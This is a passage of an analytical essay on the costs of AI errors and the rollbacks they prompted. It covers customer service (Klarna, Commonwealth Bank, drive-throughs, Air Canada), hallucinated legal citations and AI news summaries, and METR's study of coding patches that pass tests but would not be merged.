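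Klarna's figures suggest a gap of this kind. If 700 agents could handle the two thirds of chats that the assistant took, 350 agents working at the same pace could handle the remaining third. But Klarna still relied on thousands of outsourced workers, and even 2,000 would be nearly six times that number. Some of them may have answered telephones or done other work outside chat, so the true ratio is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower for the remaining third to look like ordinary chats.

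Klarna attributed $39 million of savings in 2024 to its AI assistant in the filing for its stock market listing, according to The Information, which considered the amount small given how loudly the company had talked about AI. If the assistant kept up its first month's pace for the 11 months it ran that year, it held about 25 million conversations and saved roughly $1.50 on each. Assuming the $39 million excludes the cost of mistakes, extra errors in 15% of conversations would cancel the savings if each error cost $10. At $200 per error, extra errors in under 1% of conversations would be enough. Klarna lends money, and a wrong answer about a missed payment or a debt may cost much more than one about a password.

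A firm can trade r against e, because a system that escalates more will make fewer mistakes. Escalating a contact is worthwhile when the chance of an extra error multiplied by L exceeds the cost of a person. If a person can handle a simple contact for $3, the system should hand it over once that chance passes 30% for a $10 error, or 1.5% for a $200 error. To follow this rule, the system must be able to tell its likely failures from its likely successes, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. It must also be able to estimate roughly what each mistake would cost, and a pass-or-fail benchmark such as tau-bench does not test that ability.

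Customers seem to notice problems with escalation more than they notice errors. CX Dive cites a 2024 survey by Verint, which sells customer service software, in which more than two thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot. Their most common complaint was that the bot could not answer the question. An unanswered question does the firm little harm if the customer reaches a person at once, but perhaps a great deal if the bot makes that difficult. Siemiatkowski's promise that a human would always be available was about escalation.

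### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and a forecast of calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff, reportedly by 2,000 a week. In August the bank cancelled the job cuts and apologised.

The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's account from the start. *WIN*, the union's notice to its members, says that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it said the bank would not be open about its call volumes. The bank withdrew the cut days before a hearing on 25 August. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue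 for several months.

The bank's public statement was vaguer, telling Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were therefore not redundant. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* includes the same statement. The tribunal case probably influenced the wording, because a redundancy in Australia is genuine only if the employer no longer needs the job. The bank let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment.

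The cut is hard to justify even on the bank's own figure. Forty-five people working a standard Australian week of 38 hours supply 1,710 hours, so each of the 2,000 avoided calls would have had to take 51 minutes to free that much time. At ten minutes a call, the saving would be about nine full-time jobs. The bank may have counted other savings, or expected the bot to take many more calls later, but it did not say so.

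The bot may also have taken the shorter calls, since voice bots most easily handle questions about balances and opening hours. The true saving would then be even smaller. That would fit the mechanism described above, but the evidence is missing because neither side published the bot's error rate, the share of calls it passed to staff, or how long the remaining calls took.

Neither side showed that the bot caused the rise in calls. Some summaries of the case, including the one in Quartz, say that the bot produced more calls, but the union said in its notice only that calls were rising while the bank claimed they were falling. Calls could have risen because the bot annoyed people into calling twice, or for unrelated reasons. The bot could even have removed 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased by more than that. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre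 staff, so a fairly small error in forecasting call volume could wipe out the whole cut. The case is good evidence that the bank planned badly, but only weak evidence about what its bot could do.

The 45 restored jobs are a small exception to the bank's existing move toward AI and job cuts. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank is extending an AI agent that connects customers to the appropriate support. The saving depends on this sorting, which determines who gets a person and which person they get. The bank has also kept cutting jobs elsewhere. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reports the bank's denial that those jobs are going overseas, and in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) the union calls the latest redundancies "savage". In November 2026, according to The Queenslander's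 *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), the heads of all four big banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of such cuts.

### Drive-throughs, where mistakes are cheap and so is the work

McDonald's tried AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years, in a test with IBM that covered more than 100 restaurants, and switched the system off in the summer of 2024. Taking these orders looks easier to automate than answering a bank's telephone, because the menu is short, the customer can read the order on a screen, and a wrong burger costs a few dollars. Ivanova recalls two mistakes that customers made famous: the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream, and it gave one person an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Employees went back to taking the orders, though the company said it still expected to use voice ordering one day.

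McDonald's is unusual in having released figures. In June 2021, when ten Chicago restaurants were using an early version of the system, the company's chief executive said that it got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to take over about a fifth of them. So r was about 0.2. The extra error rate is harder to estimate, because employees also get orders wrong and he did not give their error rate.

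The formula shows why these figures might not be good enough, even when mistakes are cheap. An order takes a minute or two of an employee's time, so H is small. If H is $0.50, A is $0.10 and r is 0.2, the saving before errors is $0.30 per order. If a wrong order costs $3 in food and time, the system only breaks even when its error rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of staff, as with 85% accuracy against 95%. These costs are invented, and a better system could easily come out ahead, but when automation saves so little per order, even a modest rate of cheap errors can cancel the saving.

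The saving also depends on whether the restaurant can use the staff time the system frees. Somebody has to be ready to take over within seconds when the system fails, because a line of cars is waiting. If that person cannot do other work in between, the restaurant still pays for a full-time order taker as well as the software. Unlike a single drive-through lane, a bank or payments firm can queue escalated customers and share a pool of staff across thousands of them.

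Taco Bell put AI voice ordering in more drive-throughs than McDonald's did and pulled back less, keeping the system but returning some of the work to staff. By August 2025 the system was in more than 500 drive-throughs, and the company said it was reconsidering where to use it. Customers had posted videos of its failures, including one in which a man ordered 18,000 cups of water. The chain's technology chief said that people might do the job better in busy restaurants with long lines, and that the company would advise its restaurants on when to use the AI and when to have staff step in.

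Its reasoning about busy restaurants fits the formula, because a mistake in a long line delays every car behind and so costs more than the same mistake in an empty lane. If the cost of an error in the example above doubled to $6, the break-even rate would halve to 5%. The water order is a different problem, because the customer in that video was trying to make the system fail. An employee would have recognized the prank and asked for the real order, but a test run on ordinary customers would not have included him.

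Neither chain published an error rate for the system it was running when it changed course, so the 2021 figures are the only ones available. They describe a speech system that predates the current generation of language models. The McDonald's case fits the mechanism reasonably well for the technology of that time, but it is little evidence of whether a 2026 model could take the orders.

### Air Canada, where one answer went to court

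In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

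Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024, the tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the answer against another page of the site. The tribunal awarded him C$812, including interest and fees. Ivanova gives the refund as $880, which is about what he had asked for.

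The award is a rare public measurement of L, but it is the smallest part of what the error cost the airline, which also had to defend the claim and saw the story reported around the world. At the invented saving of $3.70 per contact, the airline would need more than 150 successful conversations to pay for the award alone. The ruling also put the cost of wrong answers on the firm, which closed off the option of keeping L low by leaving customers to bear that cost. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but other firms' lawyers could read this one.

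How often the chatbot was wrong is unknown, because nobody has published how many conversations it held or how many of its other answers were mistaken, so e could have been one in a hundred or one in a million. Moffatt was an unusual customer, since he saved a screenshot and spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. Others who got the same answer may have paid without complaining. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the error predates almost every benchmark discussed here, and the airline did not say what technology the chatbot used. Reporters who looked at the airline's website soon after the ruling found no chatbot on it, but it is unclear whether Air Canada removed it because of the case.

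### Which of the cases fit

To test the mechanism properly, an outsider would need the share of contacts escalated, the extra error rate and the cost of an error. The firms disclosed very little of this.

| Case | Share left to people (r) | Errors (e) | Cost of an error (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | About a third | None published; 25% fewer repeat inquiries | None published |
| Commonwealth Bank | None published | None published | None published |
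| McDonald's | About a fifth, in 2021 | About 15% of orders, in 2021, with no figure for staff | None published |
| Taco Bell | None published | Customers' videos | None published |
| Air Canada | None published | One known error | C$812, before other costs |

Klarna fits this pattern best. Its chief executive blamed an excessive focus on cost, its spokesperson said that AI handled the easy inquiries, and the automated share stayed at two thirds while the firm looked for better people to handle the rest. Leggett raised a rival explanation. Klarna was preparing to go public, and may have had reasons to advertise first its savings and then its concern for customers. It listed in September 2025, four months after the announcement about human agents. But that motive does not explain why the firm still needed thousands of outsourced workers for a third of its inquiries.

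Old numbers make it plausible that a hard minority of cases decided the outcome at McDonald's. Taco Bell's remarks about busy restaurants suggest the same, but they include no numbers. There is too little public data on Commonwealth Bank to tell, and a simple mistake in forecasting calls would explain all of it. The Air Canada case shows that a wrong answer can be expensive, but not how many answers were wrong.

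The most useful missing figure is the average cost of a contact handled by a person, before and after automation. Each firm could have calculated it from its own payroll and call records. If human-handled contacts became longer and more expensive on average as the automated share rose, the AI was taking the easy work and the automated share overstated the savings. If their average length and cost stayed the same, the AI was taking a representative sample of the work, and a firm with a high automated share would have had good reason to cut staff in proportion.

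## Legal work and news: errors that look correct and are costly to check

A customer who gets no useful answer from a chatbot knows at once that something has gone wrong, but a lawyer whose AI draft cites a nonexistent court decision sees a plausible case name, a volume and page number, and a summary in the right style. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader can usually tell them apart only by looking them up. This takes time, which reduces what a law firm or newsroom gains from automation. If it skips the checking, someone else may find the errors first.

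### How checking uses up the saving

If AI saves D hours of drafting, and the draft contains n statements that each take c hours to check, then

time saved = D − nc

In an invented example, a lawyer needs 20 hours to write a brief without AI and 12 hours with an AI draft, so D is 8 hours. The brief cites 40 cases. The lawyer needs 12 minutes to check each citation properly, which involves opening the decision, finding the passage and deciding whether it supports the argument. Checking all 40 takes 8 hours, which cancels the saving.

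Checking only that each case exists might take a minute per citation, which would leave a saving of 7 hours and 20 minutes. But at least one US federal appeals court requires more than this check. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers over briefs that cited nonexistent cases. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court wrote that a competent lawyer must go beyond confirming that citations are real and "must also read and reason".

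Carlton Fields, a US firm that bars generative AI for legal research, takes a stricter view. Its article *Why Our Firm Still Prohibits Generative AI for Legal Research* (2026) argues that adequate checking means redoing the research from scratch. That is roughly right for a lawyer new to the subject, but one who already knows most of the cases might need three minutes for each, or two hours in all, and would still save six of the eight hours.

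Checking only a sample of a brief's citations can miss the bad ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found that GPT-5.1, in the free version of ChatGPT, invented or garbled 6.57% of its legal citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would contain two or three bad ones on average, and 93% of such briefs would contain at least one. If three of the 40 are bad, a random sample of ten misses all three about 41% of the time.

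Checking a sample is enough when each error does little harm. Suppose a publisher uses AI to add topic labels to 10,000 old articles, which would take a person a minute each, or 167 hours in total. Checking every label at 30 seconds each would use up half the saving, but checking a random 300 takes two and a half hours. If nine of those are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.6%, and the publisher can accept the whole batch as long as a few hundred wrong labels do little harm. A sample isn't enough for the lawyer, who has to find every wrong citation.

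A firm that considers only its own costs will check a statement when

q × d × L > cost of the check

where q is the chance that the statement is wrong, d the chance that somebody outside the firm notices, and L, as before, the cost of an error. Twelve minutes of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour costs $80. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In the entries that Charlotin lists for late April and early May 2026, the penalties for lawyers run from $1,000 to $17,200. At $1,000, a full check pays only if the chance of an error that somebody notices is above 8%, which is higher than GPT-5.1's error rate. At $17,200 the threshold is about 0.5%. This leaves out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, but it fits the complaint of one Indiana federal court, which Liu and colleagues quote, that "lesser sanctions have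 been insufficient to deter the conduct".

Software can reduce the work of checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs and planted five kinds of errors in it. Most of the excerpts came from federal appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used generative AI. GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web before judging each citation.

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
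|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. These shares also leave out false alarms, each of which takes a lawyer time to check. Still, a firm can now catch invented cases almost for free, though it still has to find real cases that do not support the claims they are cited for.

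Newer models can add to the checking in legal work. Liu and colleagues found that these models put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to verify, so both n and c rise. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues more generally that double-checking can use up the hours AI saves and that busy workers will start to skip it. Programmers who review AI-written code face the same trade-off.

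### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and judges first paid wide attention to the problem in June 2023, when Judge Kevin Castel of New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Castel attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling, and that the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported its text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. For a few days, a lawyer who looked the case up there could have found it.

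Large firms with formal safeguards have since made the same mistake. In April 2026, the elite Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with about three dozen errors. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that some were invented passages from real cases and others were clerical slips that the firm said were unrelated to AI. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm admitted its staff had not followed its AI policy and its separate citation review had also missed the errors. The firm's letter to the judge did not name the AI tool.

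In July 2025 a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers from Butler Snow, a firm defending Alabama's prison system, and removed them from the case over citations that ChatGPT had invented. Wisner Baum's *AI in the Courtroom Is Becoming a Malpractice Risk for Law Firms* cites the Associated Press for this. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London, apparently from an AI answer in a web search. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the report, in which two judges call the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

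The totals below, from Charlotin's database, give a sense of the growth. They come from Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026), Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the marketing site Elite Content Marketer, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

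| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 90 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.5 |
| 23 April 2026 | 1,333 | 5.4 |
| 14 September 2026 | 2,041 | 4.9 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 4.2 |

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it omits errors that nobody caught or that a judge ignored. About 60% of the US cases up to June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. The totals are small compared with the courts' caseload. About 720 of the cases were in US federal courts, which had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

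### Many sanctions, few rollbacks

Courts have issued many sanctions and warnings over such errors, but very few law firms are known to have rolled back AI because of them, either by withdrawing it from their lawyers or by restricting its use. Sullivan & Cromwell re-checked its other filings in the case and kept its AI tools. Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm whose lawyers had filed invented cases, warned its staff in February 2025 that they must independently verify every case AI finds. Kowatek's *AI making up cases can get lawyers fired, scandalized law firm warns* (2025) quotes a letter in which the firm described this as an existing instruction.

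Hill Dickinson, a British-based law firm with more than a thousand staff, seems closer to a rollback. BBC's *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use* reports that in early 2025 the firm blocked general access to several AI tools and told staff to request permission. It did so because of heavy use, including more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in a week, much of it outside the firm's policy. No error prompted the restriction. The firm told the Law Gazette that this was not a ban and that its policy dated from September 2024. Carlton Fields is not a case of rollback either, since it never allowed AI for research.

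Courts have prompted some changes in practice that add or reinforce human sign-off. In January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require anyone who files a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist.

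Rollbacks are rare in law partly because law firms never officially removed the human check. A lawyer who signs a brief has always been responsible for its contents, so a firm can respond to an error by telling people to follow the existing rules, and there is often no automation decision to reverse. At Sullivan & Cromwell, an officially required check failed in practice, so the case is stronger evidence about how people behave when a draft looks finished than about whether the firm should use AI.

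Two American judges did change their procedures. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew rulings in July 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, and that both later told the Senate their staff had used AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the changes. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites, which is a fairly clear case of added human sign-off. Neals issued a written ban on using AI to draft opinions, but he said in his letter that he had already told staff verbally not to use AI, so the ban restates an old rule.

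The errors in Wingate's order were obvious. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent decision. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled his later injunction in the case and ordered a new judge to take over. Evidently, a person correcting an AI draft can fix the errors that others have pointed out and still miss another.

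The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, which sold an online subscription advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", rather than against the service's users. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check its quality. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer. The order restricts the company's advertising claims but does not require it to withdraw the service. The case provides no error rate, because the FTC's complaint was partly that the company had not tested the service.

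### News: pauses, corrections and a partial return

News organisations have reversed automation more openly. In early 2023 the technology site Futurism revealed that CNET, a consumer technology publication, had been running AI-drafted articles on personal finance. One gave the first-year interest on $10,000 saved at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. CNET reviewed all 77 articles, corrected 41 and paused the project. That August Gannett, the largest US newspaper chain by circulation, paused AI-written reports of high school sports after readers mocked their stilted phrases and unfilled placeholders for team names. Both systems predate current models by several generations, so these cases are now mainly of historical interest.

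Apple's reversal came later and affected far more people. In late 2024, iPhones began to condense groups of notifications into short AI-written summaries. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely said that the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. Another summary in January named the winner of a darts final that had not yet taken place. Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps that month. It brought news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26, as an opt-in feature with a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

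The return does not show that Apple solved the problem, since the warning leaves the checking to readers, who can open the story if they care enough. The pause is weak evidence about the best models of the time, because the summaries came from a small model that runs on the phone. It is better evidence about scale, since Apple put unreviewed text under other organisations' names on millions of screens, where even a low error rate would regularly produce false headlines.

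Later reversals by publishers have been narrower. In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times removed an AI feature that offered opposing viewpoints from a column about the Ku Klux Klan, after the feature's output seemed to play down the group's racism, but kept it on other opinion pieces. The New York Times reported the same month that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries since the start of the year. Bloomberg continued to publish AI summaries. Axios reports that in 2026 a news outlet fired a reporter who covered AI and who had published invented quotes. As in the legal cases, the employer treated the error as one person's failure to check.

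### The broadcasters' test of AI answers

The largest test of AI on news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) followed up a BBC study from February 2025 to check whether the problems found there had eased and whether they were isolated. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Their journalists marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

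EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, which could leave a reader believing something false, affected 20%.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall 45% rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. A firm choosing among these products would have learned more from the separate scores than from the overall rate.

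The test has two weaknesses as evidence of how AI compares with people. The broadcasters did not mark journalists' answers in the same way, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 20%. They also compete with these assistants for readers and are lobbying regulators about them, which gives them some reason to mark strictly, but they are unusually well qualified to recognise distorted accounts of their own stories. The EBU found some improvement since the BBC's first round and said it wanted to repeat the research regularly. The results date from October 2025, so they describe models at least a year old.

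### Who finds the error

An error leads to a reversal only after somebody notices it, and the firm that made it is seldom the first to do so.

| Error | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | The opposing law firm | Apology and a re-check of other filings |
| Judge Wingate's order | The state's lawyers, then a news outlet | New review rules in his chambers |
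| A brief in Delaware | The court | Fines for two lawyers |
| CNET's finance articles | Another news site | Corrections and a pause |
| Gannett's sports reports | Readers | A pause |
| Apple's summaries | The BBC, whose alerts it had condensed | A pause, then an optional version |

Opponents in a lawsuit find errors quickly because they already read the other side's citations as part of their job, and an error helps their client. Lawyers for Mississippi questioned Wingate's order two days after he issued it. A court may take much longer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge in the Delaware case imposed the sanctions the year after the lawyers filed the brief. The opponent's check weakens when the opponent also relies on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a Mississippi case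 in which lawyers on both sides had relied on it.

The person who finds an error often has to do the checking that its author skipped. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Such orders raise L and shift the expense of checking back to the person who skipped it.

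Readers quickly notice obvious errors. Anyone could see that Gannett's placeholders were wrong, but CNET's faulty arithmetic stayed up until another publication looked for mistakes. Invented people are even harder to spot. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted at least five invented EFF experts in two months. An ordinary reader has no reason to doubt such a quote, and only the supposed employer can tell immediately that the person doesn't exist.

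False references in scientific papers often go unnoticed because few people have much reason to check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Papers have no opposing counsel to look for errors, and an author rarely faces consequences for a false reference. The courts' total of about 2,300 decisions therefore reflects how closely people read court filings as much as how often AI invents things. A firm that publishes convincing errors in a field where nobody checks may never have to roll anything back.

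### Whether the error rate has fallen

The rise in court cases during 2025 came mostly from wider use. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive models behind the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was significantly worse than the best of its predecessors. Meanwhile, the number of decisions in Charlotin's database grew about eightfold between April and December 2025. Part of that growth came from Charlotin's searching, since he started the database only that April, but about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025.

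Since then the number of cases has stopped growing, while AI use has kept spreading. Robert reports that the database holds 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More users without more cases would mean that fewer errors per user reach a judge's decision.

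The fall is probably smaller than the quarterly figures suggest, because cases reach the database late. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases were added later. If Charlotin is still missing a similar share of the third quarter's cases, there were about 500 of them and no decline. The number of cases added per day, which does not depend on the dates of the decisions, fell by about a fifth between the winter and the autumn. British figures suggest a rise instead. Lee, a barrister, had counted 76 confirmed and suspected cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These numbers are small, but they rule out a general collapse.

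Even a real fall in the number of decisions might not come from the models. Lawyers may have become more careful or started running citation checkers, and judges may have tired of writing about the subject. Robert links to an article in Texas Lawyer suggesting that subtler mistakes may be replacing fake citations. A misread case is harder to catch than an invented one, so the number of decisions could fall even if the number of errors did not.

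Specialist legal tools search a case database before they answer, which is meant to prevent fabrication. Magesh and colleagues tested the leading ones in 2024 and found, according to UNC Law Library, that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That rate applies to whole answers, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57% of citations. At 6.57%, a draft with ten citations would contain a bad one about half the time. Charlotin's sanctions entries for April 2026 still include lawyers who had used LexisNexis products and CoCounsel, an assistant from Thomson Reuters. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's finding that most vendors had overstated how well their tools avoid hallucinations and later retreated from those claims, at least implicitly.

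Results on general factual accuracy are mixed, and Elite Content Marketer collects several of them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024, 35% a year later and 28.79% in January 2026. NewsGuard attributed the first rise partly to chatbots no longer declining to answer questions. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 6% higher. A model that attempts more questions can get more right and more wrong, and an accuracy score that gives no credit for declining to answer shows only the improvement.

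The choice of model matters at least as much as the date. In May 2026, the share of summaries containing claims absent from the source document ranged from 1.8% to 24.2% across the models that the software firm Vectara tests. Even 1.8% would be too high for the lawyer with 40 citations. For 95% of such briefs to have no bad citations without any checking, a model would need an error rate of about 0.13% per citation, roughly one-fiftieth of GPT-5.1's.

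## Coding: passing the tests and being fit to merge and run

A programmer can check much of an AI system's work by running it, whereas a lawyer can check a citation only by looking it up. Being able to run the code makes coding benchmarks easy to build, and METR's time horizons are based on software tasks. If coding scores overstate what agents can do in real projects, forecasts based on those scores will predict dates that are too early.

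### What unit tests can and cannot check

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, a set of edits that somebody else reviews. In an open-source project, the reviewer is often a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, who asks for changes or merges the edits into the main version. SWE-bench Verified consists of old problems that programmers fixed in this way. The agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs unit tests written by the people who made the original fix. Unit tests are short programs that give code a known input and compare the result with the right answer.

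A unit test covers only the behaviour its author thought of, and it ignores how the code is written. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined these gaps using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but the code that passed often could not be merged without changes. The usual faults were too few tests written by the agent, missing documentation, bad formatting, and code that was wordy, fragile or hard to read.

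*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a benchmark built by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go to the file.

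Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI points out, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular fix.

### What maintainers would merge

To measure the difference, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to judge patches (sets of edits) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. Most of the patches had passed the tests. METR included 31 that had failed, mainly to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks.

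The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had been merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough to merge, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

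After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The table gives approximate averages for the five models, calculated from METR's counts and gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainer would merge | Merge rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 56% | 21% | 32% |
| Original human fixes | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap between 18 and 30 points, so there is a gap across the whole range.

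Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others only for their quality. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. The merge rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality, so a forecaster who watched only the merge rate would have missed this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in quality.

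METR also calculated time horizons from the same data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it was based on the maintainers' decisions. If that ratio stayed fixed, the maintainer-based horizon would reach any given length two and a half to three doublings after the test-based one, or about a year later at the recent doubling time of 129 days. This estimate is rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

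A growing gap would affect long forecasts more than a constant one, because it would slow the trend rather than only delay it. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). This is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis includes only models that led the field on release, and the gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

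METR says that its results do not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. However, METR told the maintainers not to hold missing tests against a patch, which favoured the AI.

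### Newer models and real pull requests

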